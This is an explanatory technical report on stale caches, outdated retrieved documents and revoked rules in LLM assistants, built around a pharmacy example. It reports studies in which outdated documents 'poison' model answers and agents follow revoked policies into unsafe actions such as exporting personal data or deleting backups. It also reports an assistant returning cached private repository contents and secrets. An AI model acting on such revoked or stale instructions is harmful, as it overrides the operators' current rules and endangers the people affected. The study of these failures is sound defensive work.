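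An operator can test whether cached answers pass through an output filter by caching a harmless answer that contains an invented word, adding a filter that blocks the word, and asking the question again. If the word comes back, cached answers skip the filter. On Kong, the pharmacy's own software could then filter these answers, because the gateway adds a header to each reply showing whether it came from the cache and how old it is.

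Kong can also honour a standard web header, `no-cache`, which requires the cache to check with the original source before reusing a reply. But Kong warns that most AI services attach this header to every reply, so the cache is never used when this option is on. The option makes sense only for operators who run their own models and control the headers.

### The answer that arrives after the purge

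A purge deletes what is in the cache at that moment, so it can miss an answer that the model is still writing.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | A customer's question misses the cache, and the model starts an answer from the old leaflet. |
| 3 s | The staff have loaded the new leaflet and purge the cache. The unfinished answer is not there to delete. |
| 8 s | The model finishes, and the software stores the old advice with a TTL of 24 hours. |

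The cache returns the old advice for another day, even though the staff did everything in the right order. Dropbox describes the same race in its own systems when the purge happens before the data changes.

Slow generation makes this race much more likely with language models than with ordinary databases. Suppose the assistant starts a new answer about the medicine every 40 seconds on average, and each takes 8 seconds. The average number in progress is the rate multiplied by the duration, or $8/40=0.2$. If questions arrive at random, the chance that a purge misses at least one answer is

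$$1-e^{-0.2}\approx 0.18.$$

At Facebook, the software typically filled the gap within a few milliseconds. At 5 milliseconds, the chance would be about one in 8,000.

The pharmacy can prevent the race by checking the version again before writing to the cache.

```
version_at_start = current_version()
answer = run_model(question, current_leaflet())
in one indivisible step:
    if current_version() == version_at_start:
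        cache.set(question, answer, ttl=24 hours)
```

The software reads version 52 at 0 seconds. The staff raise it to 53 before the purge, so at 8 seconds the numbers differ and the software does not store the answer. The comparison and the write must happen in one step, or the version could change between them. The customer who asked at 0 seconds still receives the old advice unless the software also compares the versions before replying and generates a new answer if they differ.

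Including the version number in the cache key gives the same protection if the software builds the key before it generates the answer. If the version changes from 52 to 53 during generation, the old answer is stored under 52, where new requests won't find it. If the software builds the key only when it stores the answer, the old answer is stored under 53 and served as current.

The staff should also load the new leaflet before raising the version, and the software should read the version before reading the leaflet. Otherwise, an answer based on the old leaflet can carry the new version number. Meta (2022) reports a similar bug. A cache read an old record, a database transaction then changed both the record and its version number, and the cache read the new number. A later error-handling step deleted the item only if its version was out of date, so the old data stayed in the cache indefinitely.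 If the cache had read the version first, the worst result would have been new data with an old number, which a version check would reject.

The pharmacy also has to keep the current version outside the cached answers. Comparing an arriving answer with the cached entry would usually stop old data from replacing new data. But Meta points out that if the cache has dropped the newer entry to make room, there is nothing left to compare. Purging the entry causes the same problem.

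### Leases

Nishtala and colleagues prevented the race at Facebook with *leases*. When a lookup finds nothing, the cache issues a 64-bit token tied to the requested key, and the software must present that token to store a value.

```
0 s   lookup for key K misses; the cache issues token T for K
3 s   purge of K arrives; the cache cancels T
8 s   software tries to store the old answer with T; the cache rejects it
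```

This works at Facebook because each purge specifies an exact key, so the cache can cancel the token even though it has no value stored for that key. A purge by tag or keyword normally searches only finished entries and would leave the token valid. The pharmacy would have to attach the leaflet's identifier to the token once the index search had selected that leaflet, and cancel all tokens with that identifier during the purge. For an answer cache, a version check is probably simpler.

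Leases also reduce the load after a purge. Facebook's cache issued at most one token for each key every 10 seconds, and other requests for the key waited briefly and tried again. For a set of especially busy keys, this cut the peak load on the databases from 17,000 to 1,300 queries per second. In the pharmacy's cache, the same limit would stop hundreds of customers with the same question from each starting a new answer, although differently worded questions would still have different keys.

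Refusing all writes for a fixed time after a purge is simpler but less reliable. Facebook used a two-second block while it filled new cache servers from existing ones. In the pharmacy example, a two-second block would end at 5 seconds, 3 seconds before the old answer arrives.

### Copies that miss the purge

If the pharmacy has cache servers in London and Sydney, the purge has to reach both. If the Sydney server is unreachable at 3 seconds, it will still have Monday's answer when it comes back. Facebook dealt with this by holding the deletions for an unresponsive server and resending them once it recovered.

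A purge can also arrive too early. If Sydney has its own copy of the leaflet index and the purge arrives before the new leaflet, the model will write the old advice again when the next customer asks. Facebook sent deletions to distant regions through the same channel as the database updates, which kept a deletion from arriving before the change that caused it. When a user changed a record from a distant region, the software also set a temporary marker there so that later lookups went to the main database until the local copy caught up. This made some requests slower but reduced the risk of reading old data. The pharmacy should likewise send its version numbers with the leaflets. Otherwise, Sydney could pair version number 53 with the text of version 52.

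Meta also checks whether purges have worked. Its monitoring service, Polaris, receives the same purge messages as the cache servers and then queries every copy as an ordinary user would. If a copy returns an older version, Polaris tries again later and reports an error if the problem persists after a set period, such as one, five or ten minutes. These measurements helped Meta reduce the share of writes to its TAO cache that were still inconsistent after five minutes from about one in a million to fewer than one in ten billion.

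The pharmacy could do something similar by sending a list of known questions to every server after the purge. However, Meta can look up the exact key that changed, while a semantic cache could still hold the old advice under a wording nobody tested. Checking each answer's version before serving it would cover those wordings too. A server that cannot get the current version number should run the model or refer the customer to a pharmacist instead of serving a stored answer.

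### Prefix caches and precomputed documents

Editing a system prompt also means recomputing part of the prefix cache. The stored numbers for each token depend on that token and everything before it, so the model can't reuse them from the first changed token onward. If the pharmacy's system prompt is 2,000 tokens long and the staff change a rule at token 1,500, the model can reuse at most the first 1,499. It has to process the rest again, including any unchanged leaflet that follows. Developers therefore usually put the text that changes least at the beginning. A change outside the prompt, such as a new output filter, leaves the prefix cache valid.

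Some RAG systems compute these numbers for each document in advance, so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text for every question. If the software looks up the numbers by the document's name, the model may still use those computed for the old leaflet after the index contains the new one. The software therefore has to recompute the numbers whenever the document changes, and it's safest to look them up by a hash of the text along with the model's version. If the system computed a document's numbers with other text in front of it, a change to that text also invalidates them.

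Changing "may" to "must not" in the leaflet's second paragraph also alters the numbers for every later paragraph, even though the wording there is the same, so the software has to recompute everything from the change onward.

### Stored plans and reasoning shortcuts

An assistant can also store the result of a chain of reasoning and reuse it as a shortcut for similar questions. *Many Steps into One*, published in October 2026, compares ways of removing such shortcuts when facts change. Each test question required two to four linked lookups in a knowledge base. A shortcut replaced those lookups with a table of answers the system had worked out earlier. The answers went out of date when the researchers edited the underlying facts.

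The recommended system drops a shortcut as soon as it receives a notice that the facts have changed. Statistical monitoring doesn't need notices. It checks a random 10 per cent of questions against the knowledge base and keeps a running score for each shortcut,

$$S_n=\max(0,\;S_{n-1}+f_n),$$

where $f_n$ is positive for a wrong answer and negative for a right one. When the score reaches a threshold, the system retires the shortcut.

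Existing systems often give right and wrong answers equal weight, which can hide a partial change. Suppose a shortcut's error rate rises from 5 per cent to 25 per cent. With +1 for a wrong answer and −1 for a right one, the score changes by an average of $0.25-0.75=-0.5$ per check, so the shortcut appears healthy. With +7 for a wrong answer and −1 for a right one, the average change is $1.75-0.75=+1$, and the score climbs towards the threshold. For a healthy shortcut, still wrong 5 per cent of the time, the average change is $0.35-0.95=-0.6$, so the score tends to stay near zero. The weight of 7 is based on the two error rates, since $\ln(0.25/0.05)/\ln(0.95/0.75)$ is about 6.8.

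These are the results for the model Qwen3-8B, averaged over 30 simulations of 200,000 questions each.

| Method | Correct answers | Model calls per question | Stale answers per 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcuts | 37.9% | 3.26 | 0 |
| Keep every shortcut | 53.4% | 1.45 | 1,290 |
| Equal-weight counter (in the style of a system called ExpeL) | 61.3% | 1.75 | 967 |
| Drop on notice, with every notice received | 64.8% | 2.56 | 0 |
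| Statistical monitoring without notices | 65.0% | 2.52 | 70 |

Dropping on notice and monitoring are almost equal in accuracy and model calls, and differ mainly in stale answers. For the pharmacy, the 70 stale answers would be a strong reason to send notices. Monitoring is still a useful backup for missed notices. Adding it cut stale answers per 10,000 questions from 125 to 13 when 80 per cent of changes were announced, and from 325 to 28 when half were.

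Both methods need more model calls than keeping every shortcut, partly because they test a shortcut against ordinary reasoning before trusting it. In one example, a shortcut needed 33 checked answers to qualify. If the system checks one answer in ten, that takes about 330 questions, so a shortcut for a question customers ask once a week would need more than six years to qualify.

Dropping a shortcut on notice of a change can also lose useful answers. In a test based on the history of Wikidata, an online knowledge base, the changes were mostly small, typically affecting 3.3 per cent of a shortcut's answers in a year. Dropping shortcuts on notice in this test lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points compared with keeping them until monitoring found a problem.

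Storing the method instead of the answer may be a better remedy. When the system saved only a plan, meaning the sequence of lookups, and ran it again on the current facts, it gave 95 stale answers per 10,000 questions even though it never removed a plan. Testing and monitoring the plans cut this to 16 and raised accuracy to 66.8 per cent, with 2.46 model calls per question. For the pharmacy, this would mean saving "read the current leaflet, then check for safety notices" instead of "yes, you can take both". A plan can still fail if the procedure changes, for example if the pharmacy moves its safety notices to a database that the plan does not search.

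These results depend on checking answers exactly, which the experiments did with knowledge bases and program tests, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. Advice about medicines often has no such automatic test, so a pharmacist might have to check it. Even with exact checks, each outdated shortcut in one comparison gave an average of 38.5 stale answers before monitoring retired it, or about 1,350 with equal-weight counters. Monitoring alone would be a poor safeguard when a single wrong answer can hurt someone.

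### When the model changes and the skill does not

A *skill* is a written procedure that an assistant loads for certain tasks. It can become less useful when the operator updates the model, even if the skill's text is still correct. Wang, Gai and colleagues (2026) measured this on six benchmarks in *Before the Next Rollout*. They use "policy" to mean the model that chooses an agent's actions, not an operator's rule. They compared a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate with each skill to its success rate with a control that lacked the skill's specific guidance, both before and after further training.

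The benefit fell for 32 per cent of skills on a benchmark of household tasks and for 54.5 per cent on one for logical reasoning. Over all six benchmarks, it fell for 58 of the 138 skills tested. The samples are small, with only 11 skills in the logic test. A skill's benefit may also fall because the model has learned part of what the skill teaches, so a fall does not necessarily mean that the skill now causes mistakes.

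Wang and colleagues also developed a way to choose which skills to review without rerunning all the tasks. They measure how the update changed a skill's influence on the model's next token, and whether the change goes against choices that earned rewards during training. On average, two thirds of the method's five highest-ranked skills had become less useful. When skills were ranked only by the size of the change, the share was 37 per cent, no better than picking at random. On the household tasks, the editing model read 77 per cent less text when it reviewed only the highest-ranked skills than when it reviewed every failure.

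The method requires both versions of the model and records from its training, which a pharmacy that rents a commercial model doesn't have. The pharmacy could instead record which model version it tested each skill with and, after an upgrade, run a sample of tasks with and without each skill.

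## What happens when outdated documents remain available for retrieval?

Even after a cache purge, the model can repeat the old advice if the old leaflet is still in the pharmacy's document index. To replace the leaflet, the software has to detect the change, split the new text into passages, embed them, insert them into the index and remove the old passages. An update that skips the last step can still look successful, because a search for the new text finds it.

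### Where old passages stay behind

Suppose the software cuts documents into passages of 256 tokens, and each passage repeats the last 32 tokens of the one before. The old leaflet has 1,000 tokens and the new one has 700.

| Passage | Tokens of the old leaflet | Tokens of the new leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–256 | 1–256 |
| 2 | 225–480 | 225–480 |
| 3 | 449–704 | 449–700 |
| 4 | 673–928 | none |
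| 5 | 897–1,000 | none |

If the software names each passage by leaflet and position, the new text overwrites old passages 1 to 3 and leaves 4 and 5 in the index. If the old leaflet described the combination as safe in a sentence at tokens 900 to 920, that sentence remains in both passages 4 and 5. If the software instead names passages by a hash of their text, a changed passage gets a new name and overwrites nothing, so all five old passages could stay.

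It's safer to label every passage with its document and version, and to remove old passages by those labels.

```
for passage in split(new_leaflet):
    index.insert(embed(passage), text=passage, doc=212, version=53)
index.delete(doc=212, version < 53)
```

If the software inserts the new version before deleting the old one, a search between the two steps can return both. If it deletes first, a search between the steps finds neither. The pharmacy can avoid both problems by limiting every search to the current version number, which the staff raise once all the new passages are in place.

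As with cache tags, this misses passages that lack the label. A web page that quotes the leaflet, or a second copy saved as a PDF, has its own identifier and stays in the index. Software that reacts only to new or edited files also misses files deleted at the source. Even after a passage is deleted from the index, its embedding may remain on disk for a while.

### Why search returns both versions

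Old and new leaflets for the same medicine share most of their wording, so both closely match a question about that medicine. The similarity formula ignores their dates.

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. To build the benchmark, they compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and matched the old and new sentences of each article. They used simple rules to discard spelling corrections and similar edits, then a small language model to pick out the edits that changed a fact. For each factual change, a larger model wrote a question with a current answer and an outdated one. For example, the answer to "Who is the current Master of the Horse?" changed from Lord de Mauley to Lord Ashton of Hyde. The benchmark has 96,124 questions, and the retrieval index holds both versions of the articles.

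An ordinary keyword search returned the current document in its top five results for 87 per cent of questions and the outdated one for 88 per cent. When the researchers made the search engine rank older documents lower, the outdated document still appeared for 50 per cent of questions, and the current one appeared for 70 per cent.

In the full system, this date-weighted search selects 20 documents, and an embedding model then picks five passages from them. The 20 documents included the current version for 78 per cent of questions and the outdated version for 59 per cent. With the better of two embedding models, the five passages included the current version for 73 per cent of questions and the outdated version for 55 per cent. If both sets of figures come from the same set-up, as seems likely, the embedding model kept each version about 93 per cent of the time, with no noticeable difference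 between them.

Two published methods that take time into account removed more outdated passages, but also lost more of the current ones. One of them, MRAG, retrieved outdated passages for only 6 per cent of questions, but found the current passage for only 32 per cent. This is probably because a text's age is a poor sign of whether it has been replaced. Most of the pharmacy's leaflets may be years old and still correct, and a search that penalises age would rank them below a recent newsletter.

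### What outdated passages do to the answer

Ouyang and colleagues also gave passages directly to three models from 2024, in a test with 10,000 questions. The prompt included the current date, the date each document was last changed, and an instruction to give an up-to-date answer or reply "Unsure" if not sure. The researchers call any wrong answer other than "Unsure" "harmful", whether or not it could hurt anyone.

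The table shows the percentages of correct and harmful answers. The remaining answers were "Unsure". Each of the first three rows also includes two irrelevant passages.

| Passages in the prompt | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 93 correct, 4 harmful | 89 correct, 5 harmful | 77 correct, 4 harmful |
| Current and outdated | 81 correct, 15 harmful | 69 correct, 19 harmful | 54 correct, 20 harmful |
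| Outdated | 14 correct, 81 harmful | 12 correct, 77 harmful | 8 correct, 69 harmful |
| No passages at all | 9 correct, 29 harmful | 4 correct, 15 harmful | 1 correct, 2 harmful |

An outdated passage on its own did far more damage than no passage, mainly because it made the models stop answering "Unsure". Llama 3.1 70B answered "Unsure" to 62 per cent of questions without passages but to only 5 per cent with the outdated passage, because the prompt now contained a specific answer and nothing that contradicted it. Its share of correct answers also rose slightly. In the full system, the models also gave fewer harmful answers when the search found neither version than when it found only the outdated one.

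For the pharmacy, having no leaflet in the index for a few minutes is therefore much safer than having only the old one. Whether it is safer than having both depends on the model. Llama 3.1 70B gave more harmful answers with no passages (29 per cent) than with both versions (15 per cent), while Qwen 2.5 7B gave far fewer with no passages (2 per cent) than with both (20 per cent).

Accuracy also depends on the order of the passages, and the best order differs between models. With only the two versions in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B was right 90 per cent of the time when the newer passage came first and 75 per cent when it came last. Qwen 2.5 7B was right 42 per cent of the time with the newer passage first and 70 per cent with it last. GPT-4o, tested on 1,000 questions, also did better with the newer passage last. If the pharmacy changes its model, it should test the order again.

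### When a document contradicts the model's weights

Once the safety notice is in the prompt, it may contradict what the model learned in training. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested such conflicts with 317 reversals of official advice and rules, each with a dated official source. Of these, 87 were in medicine. Without documents, all 12 models in one test did well on medical reversals from years ago, but their accuracy on recent ones was between 61 and 90 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87 per cent on the recent ones and GPT-4o scored 76 per cent. The results suggest that the weights often lag behind a change in medical advice, although the recent questions may simply be harder.

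A current document corrected nearly all of these errors. When the researchers gave six open-weight models the current advice, each answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 36 questions wrong without a document and got 35 of those right with one. The conditions were easy because the researchers provided a single recommendation, labelled it as the most current, and instructed the model to follow it over prior knowledge.

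Answers that depend on two linked facts seem much harder to correct. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) tested a search over a collection of updates to an older text. The search ranked the right update first at every collection size, but accuracy on such questions was at least 64 percentage points lower than when the model read the entire current text. The model's limited reasoning ability may explain part of this gap. At the pharmacy, a customer might ask whether she can take her cold remedy with the supplement. The assistant has to find out that the remedy contains the medicine before it can use the notice.

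The readiness to follow a document also works in the wrong direction, when the weights hold the new fact and the document holds the old one. Ahmed and colleagues measure this with a *poisoning rate*,

$$P=\frac{\text{answers that become wrong with the outdated document}}{\text{answers that were correct without a document}}.$$

Llama 3.1 8B answered 56 medical questions correctly without a document. When given an outdated document and told to follow it, the model got 37 of them wrong, a poisoning rate of 66 per cent. Larger models did no better, and the rate for Llama 3.1 70B was 91 per cent. Rates were lower for software questions, at 17 to 35 per cent.

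Telling the model to follow the document causes much of the damage. On medical questions that the models could answer without help, a plainly dated document without that instruction gave poisoning rates of 30 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 37 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B. Adding the instruction raised these to 66 and 75 per cent. The pharmacy's instruction to answer from the leaflets therefore probably makes a leftover leaflet more dangerous.

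The problem persisted in a newer model, an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5, where one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that had been correct. The prompts probably included an instruction to follow the document, so the figure may partly reflect the model following that instruction. The researchers tested the Claude models only without documents, so there is no comparable figure for Claude.

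### Dates and expiry notices

Adding a date to each passage helps less than one might expect. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals of advice for which official sources show when the old advice ended. They gave four models the same old document twice, changing only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. A model passed if it gave the old answer for the date when the old advice was valid and the new answer for the later date.

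When the prompt gave only dates, Qwen 2.5 72B made this switch for 6 of the 50 items and Llama 3.1 70B for 7. When the prompt also stated when the advice stopped applying, Qwen switched on all 50. Llama switched on 47 when this was written in a sentence and on all 50 when it was in a small table. The two smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, improved much less.

If the pharmacy needs to keep the old leaflet searchable, perhaps to answer questions about last year's advice, it should add a line such as "This advice stopped applying on Thursday 12 March". A heading with the publication date is probably not enough. But somebody has to know the end date and add it to every copy, so removing the old passages is simpler for most leaflets.

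A model may also identify a document as outdated and still follow it. When asked to label the documents, Llama 3.1 8B marked every outdated medical document as superseded, yet it still gave wrong answers based on some of them. Its labels would make a poor filter because it also marked 39 of the 87 current documents as superseded.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried ranking the search results partly by date, with one current and two outdated documents for each question. This lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. Missing dates removed most of the benefit, and wrong dates could favour the outdated document. For example, an old leaflet may well carry the new upload date if somebody uploads it again.

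### Storing versions in a graph

An index can also record which texts are versions of the same document. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) describes a system that does this for technical manuals. When the system adds a document, it uses a language model to read the title and version number from the first pages. It then groups the versions of each document, puts them in order, and embeds the passages with their version labels. It also compares neighbouring versions, or reads the published list of changes, and stores a description of each change as a separate entry.

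The resulting graph links categories to documents, documents to versions, and versions to their passages and changes. A language model classifies each question as a request for content, a list of versions or a change. For a question about content, the system can restrict the similarity search to one version. For a question such as "When was this function removed?", it can look up the stored changes instead of inferring the answer from several similar passages.

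On 100 questions about 34 software documents, VersionRAG answered 90 per cent correctly with the model DeepSeek-R1 70B, compared with 58 per cent for conventional retrieval. GraphRAG, which uses a language model to extract entities and relationships from the text, scored 64 per cent because its graph does not explicitly connect one version to the next. With the much smaller Llama 3 8B, the scores were closer: VersionRAG scored 55 per cent, conventional retrieval 47 per cent and GraphRAG 43 per cent.

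Only 60 of the 100 questions depended on the document version. The scores by category imply that VersionRAG got 54 of these right and conventional retrieval 23, while on the other 40 they got 36 and 35 right. Almost all of the gain therefore came from the version questions. The hardest were ten questions about changes that were not in any list of changes. VersionRAG answered six of these, and no other system answered more than one.

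Building the graph for the 34 documents took 25 minutes and cost $0.17, compared with more than five hours and $6.67 for GraphRAG. The system doesn't have to process old versions again when new ones are added. However, when Llama 3 8B built the graph, accuracy was only 74 per cent, even though the larger model handled the questions.

VersionRAG would help the pharmacy distinguish the January leaflet from the March one if searches default to the current version when a customer doesn't name one. It would help less with the regulator's notice, because the graph would not treat a separate document as a new version of the leaflet. The leaflet's latest version would still contain the passage describing the combination as safe until someone revised it.

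### Retracted papers

Scientific retractions cause the same problem, because a journal often leaves the original text available and announces the retraction in a separate notice. A passage from the middle of a retracted paper can look the same as it did before the retraction. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) confirmed recent studies' findings that some chatbots use retracted papers to answer questions.

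Language models are a poor safeguard against outdated documents. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, Konradin Metze and colleagues asked 21 chatbots to find the retracted papers in a list of 132 publications. The chatbots did not identify them reliably and gave different results when the researchers repeated the same prompts.

In another study, Mike Thelwall's team gave ChatGPT the titles and abstracts of 217 articles that had been retracted or had raised serious concerns, and asked it to rate each one 30 times. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* reports that none of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction or concern, and most of the articles received high ratings. Horizons' *AI doesn’t recognise when an article has been retracted* says the model was ChatGPT 4o-mini, which is small and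 no longer recent. The researchers did not ask about retractions because ordinary users wouldn't. The study therefore shows that the model gave no warning unprompted, but it does not show whether a search would have found the retraction or concern notices.

An operator who indexes scientific papers should store each paper's retraction status with every passage and use it to filter passages before they reach the model. The operator also has to keep checking for retractions, because a retracted paper's text may never change.

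### Private repositories in Copilot

Outdated documents can also remain available after their owner withdraws them. Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) describes how the Israeli security company found one of its code repositories through Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. The repository had briefly been public by mistake on the code-hosting site GitHub. After Lasso made it private, GitHub returned a "page not found" error, but Copilot still returned its contents because Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had saved a copy while the repository was public. ChatGPT, which also used Bing, sometimes indicated that the repository existed but did not return its contents.

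Lasso then listed repositories that had been public at some point in 2024 and searched Bing's cache for those that had since disappeared from GitHub. It recovered cached data from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations, including more than 300 private keys, tokens and other secrets. Lasso does not report retrieving all of this data through Copilot.

Lasso told Microsoft about the problem in November 2024. According to TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed through Copilot* (2025), Bing stopped showing links to cached pages in December. Lasso reported in a press release (2025) that Microsoft restricted public access to the cache in January. On 14 January, after this fix, Lasso used Copilot to retrieve code from another repository that was no longer on GitHub. Microsoft had apparently blocked public access to the cached pages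 but left them available to Copilot.

The public evidence comes almost entirely from Lasso. Lasso says Microsoft rated the issue as low severity and called the caching acceptable. Microsoft did not answer TechCrunch's questions, and Amazon disputed Lasso's claim that the problem affected it. Lasso advised the affected organisations to revoke any exposed keys, which makes any remaining copies useless. The pharmacy can't disable an old leaflet this way, so it has to find the copies and remove or label them.

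## Do agents stop following a rule that has been revoked in their memory?

Agent memory systems are often designed to keep old rules, whereas an old leaflet usually stays in a document index because somebody failed to remove it. Suppose the memory of the pharmacy's assistant contains a rule that it may use the leaflets to answer questions about interactions. On Thursday 12 March the pharmacy decides that the assistant must refer these questions to a pharmacist, and staff enter the new rule on Friday morning. Many memory systems would keep the old rule and mark it as invalid, which is known as *soft revocation*.

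| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Answer interaction questions from the leaflets | Refer interaction questions to a pharmacist |
| Applies from | 5 January | 12 March |
| Applies until | 12 March | open |
| Entered in the store | 5 January | 13 March |
| Marked invalid in the store | 13 March | no |

Keeping the old record helps with audits. If the assistant used the leaflet to answer a question on Thursday evening, the last two rows show that it had not yet received the new rule. If the staff had overwritten the old record, the assistant would appear to have broken a rule already in its memory.

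It also lets the system answer questions about the past. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) gives the example of asking, after a user has moved, where they lived in February.

Keeping the old record also makes a mistaken update easy to undo. Such mistakes are likely because a newer statement does not always replace an older one. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a new state that replaces an old one from a correction of something that was never right, and from two statements that are both valid in different contexts. If only one branch of the pharmacy adopts the new rule, a system that always follows the newest record would revoke the old rule at every branch. The staff could then restore the old rule from the stored record.

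### How Zep and Kumiho keep old records

Zep is a commercial memory service built on Graphiti, an open-source program that stores facts as links between people, things and ideas. In *Zep*, Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) write that each fact can have four dates. These correspond to the last four rows of the table: two give the period when the fact was true in the world, and two give the times when the system added it and marked it invalid.

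When a new fact arrives, Graphiti uses a language model to compare it with related stored facts. If two facts contradict each other and their periods overlap, Graphiti keeps the older fact but sets its end date to the newer fact's start date, as with 12 March in the table. Zep's *What Is a Temporal Knowledge Graph?* explains that this lets the system answer what is true now, what was true earlier, and why.

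*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) describes a different design, called Kumiho. Each change creates a new revision that nobody can edit, and a movable label, or *tag*, shows which revision is current. In Park's example, a software team decides on 15 January to use one type of interface, adds a second on 22 January, and changes its internal interface on 1 February. The tag "current" then points to the third revision and "initial" to the first. To undo the last decision, the team moves "current" back to the second revision. Kumiho also records each time a tag moves, so it can report which revision was current on a given date.

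An ordinary search in Kumiho is meant to return only tagged revisions and to leave out any item the operator has marked as deprecated, though operators can ask to see the rest. Any tag is enough, so under Park's definition an agent's search can still return the January decision, which has the "initial" tag. Kumiho passed all 49 of Park's own tests of its update rules, but those tests don't measure whether an agent still follows an old decision.

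### A test of five memory systems

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether marking a rule as revoked stops an agent from acting on it. The study covered five memory systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee) but not Kumiho.

For each of nine scenarios, the researchers stored an old policy that permitted something harmful and a current policy that forbade it. In one, the old policy let a single reviewer approve new software for release. They then asked an ordinary question about the subject and searched the store, usually for the ten closest records. They gave the text of those records to a model, which chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The model did not see the records' dates or whether they were still valid.

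The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Grok-4 and Gemma 3 27B. They ran ten trials for each pair of scenario and model, for a total of 81 pairs and 810 trials per memory system configuration. They measured the *exposure rate*, the share of pairs in which the search returned the revoked policy, and the *unsafe-action rate*, the share of trials in which the model did what the revoked policy allowed.

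The researchers also loaded the policies in two ways. In *direct insertion*, they wrote both policies in the system's own format and marked the old one as revoked where the system allowed this. In *indirect insertion*, they supplied plain text that mentioned the change, and the system had to detect it and revoke the old policy itself.

| System | Direct insertion | Indirect insertion |
|---|---|---|
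| Graphiti | Returned the revoked policy and its status | Recorded the revocation in 4 of 9 scenarios |
| Zep | Not possible | Recorded it in 6 of 9, but did not show the status |
| mem0 | Withheld the revoked policy by default | Recorded it in none |
| langmem | Deleted the old policy | Recorded it in none |
| cognee | Deleted the old policy | Recorded it in none |

A revocation can fail because the system never records it. With indirect insertion, mem0, langmem and cognee stored both the old and new policies without marking the old one as revoked, so checking for a mark in later searches could not help.

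Zep often recorded the revocation but didn't return that record to the application. The researchers could see the mark only by reading Zep's store directly. A pharmacy's software using Zep's ordinary search would receive the old rule without the mark, so it couldn't filter the rule out by status.

Graphiti's default search returns revoked facts along with current ones. It shows each fact's status, but the application has to remove the revoked ones. A developer who assumes that the search already does this gets both the revoked rule and the current one.

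Shen and colleagues' results support the claim that none of the systems handled both ways of storing a policy change. Their conclusion that no system enforces revocation by default is too strong, because mem0's default settings kept the old policy from the agent whenever that policy had an expiry mark.

Another test suggests that Graphiti often misses changes described in ordinary text. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) used 385 deliberately difficult cases of updating and forgetting, and relied on Graphiti to invalidate old facts. Graphiti did best on cases that involved dates, passing 24 per cent of them. It passed 13 per cent of those in which the update used different words from the original. These scores probably understate its ability, because Graphiti returns rewritten facts, while the test looked for details of the original wording.

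### How often did agents follow the old policy?

The main results come from direct insertion in two configurations, Graphiti with its default settings and mem0 with its default filter switched off. Both returned the revoked policy for all 81 pairs and ranked it above the current one. The table combines their 1,620 trials for each defence.

| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Prompt instruction to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
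| Output filter that checks the chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| Store-level filter that removes revoked records before the model reads them | 0% |

With mem0's filter on, the models took no unsafe actions in 810 trials with the same data. They also took none in 2,430 trials in which they never saw a revoked policy. The old policy therefore led them to the unsafe action.

The prompt instruction helped little because the models didn't know which policy had been superseded. One model, Gemma 3 27B, took slightly more unsafe actions with the instruction (43 per cent) than without it (39 per cent). The output filter did better, but the researchers gave it the text of the revoked policies, which a filter in a real product would not normally have.

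More capable models were not consistently safer. Grok-4-Fast took the unsafe action least often, in 15 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash took it most often, in 60 per cent. GPT-5.5 took it in 33 per cent.

The overall figure of 43.1 per cent combines two very different groups of scenarios. In four of them, the system prompt did not address the unsafe action, and the models took it in 81 per cent of trials. The rate was 94 per cent when the old policy allowed the export of personal data to outside vendors. In one of the four, the stored item was a command to grant access, not a policy. Excluding that scenario raises the average to 87 per cent.

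In the other five scenarios, the system prompt prohibited the unsafe action, and the rate was 12.9 per cent. Most of these failures came from one scenario about deleting backups, in which the models failed 46 per cent of the time. Its prohibition had an exception for written approval, and the old policy was worded to take precedence over other rules. In the other four scenarios, the rate was 4.6 per cent.

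Shen and colleagues never tested the same scenario with and without the prohibition repeated in the system prompt, so their results don't establish that repeating it there prevents most failures. The two groups involved different actions, and a model might refuse some of those in the second group anyway, such as deleting audit logs. The pharmacy has good reason to put its new rule in the system prompt as well as in memory, but it can't tell from these figures how much that would help.

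### Would this happen in a real product?

The test shows that a model may follow a revoked rule if the software presents it alongside the current one and doesn't indicate which is which. It doesn't reliably show how often this happens in practice.

Nine scenarios are a small sample, and repeating each one ten times adds little, because a model usually made the same choice in all ten trials. A model choosing between two actions at random would have been unsafe about half the time, well below the 81 per cent in scenarios without a prohibition. The wording may also have favoured the old policies, which tended to be more absolute than their replacements. Shen and colleagues think this helped the old policies rank first. A store whose new rules are firmer than its old ones might give quite different results.

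Leaving out the dates also makes the choice unnecessarily hard. Zep's prompt template includes the period for which each fact was valid, and Ahmed and colleagues found that a stated end date helps large models considerably. Shen and colleagues describe passing only the text as the standard practice, but a developer who follows Zep's template would probably see fewer failures, provided the system had recorded the end date.

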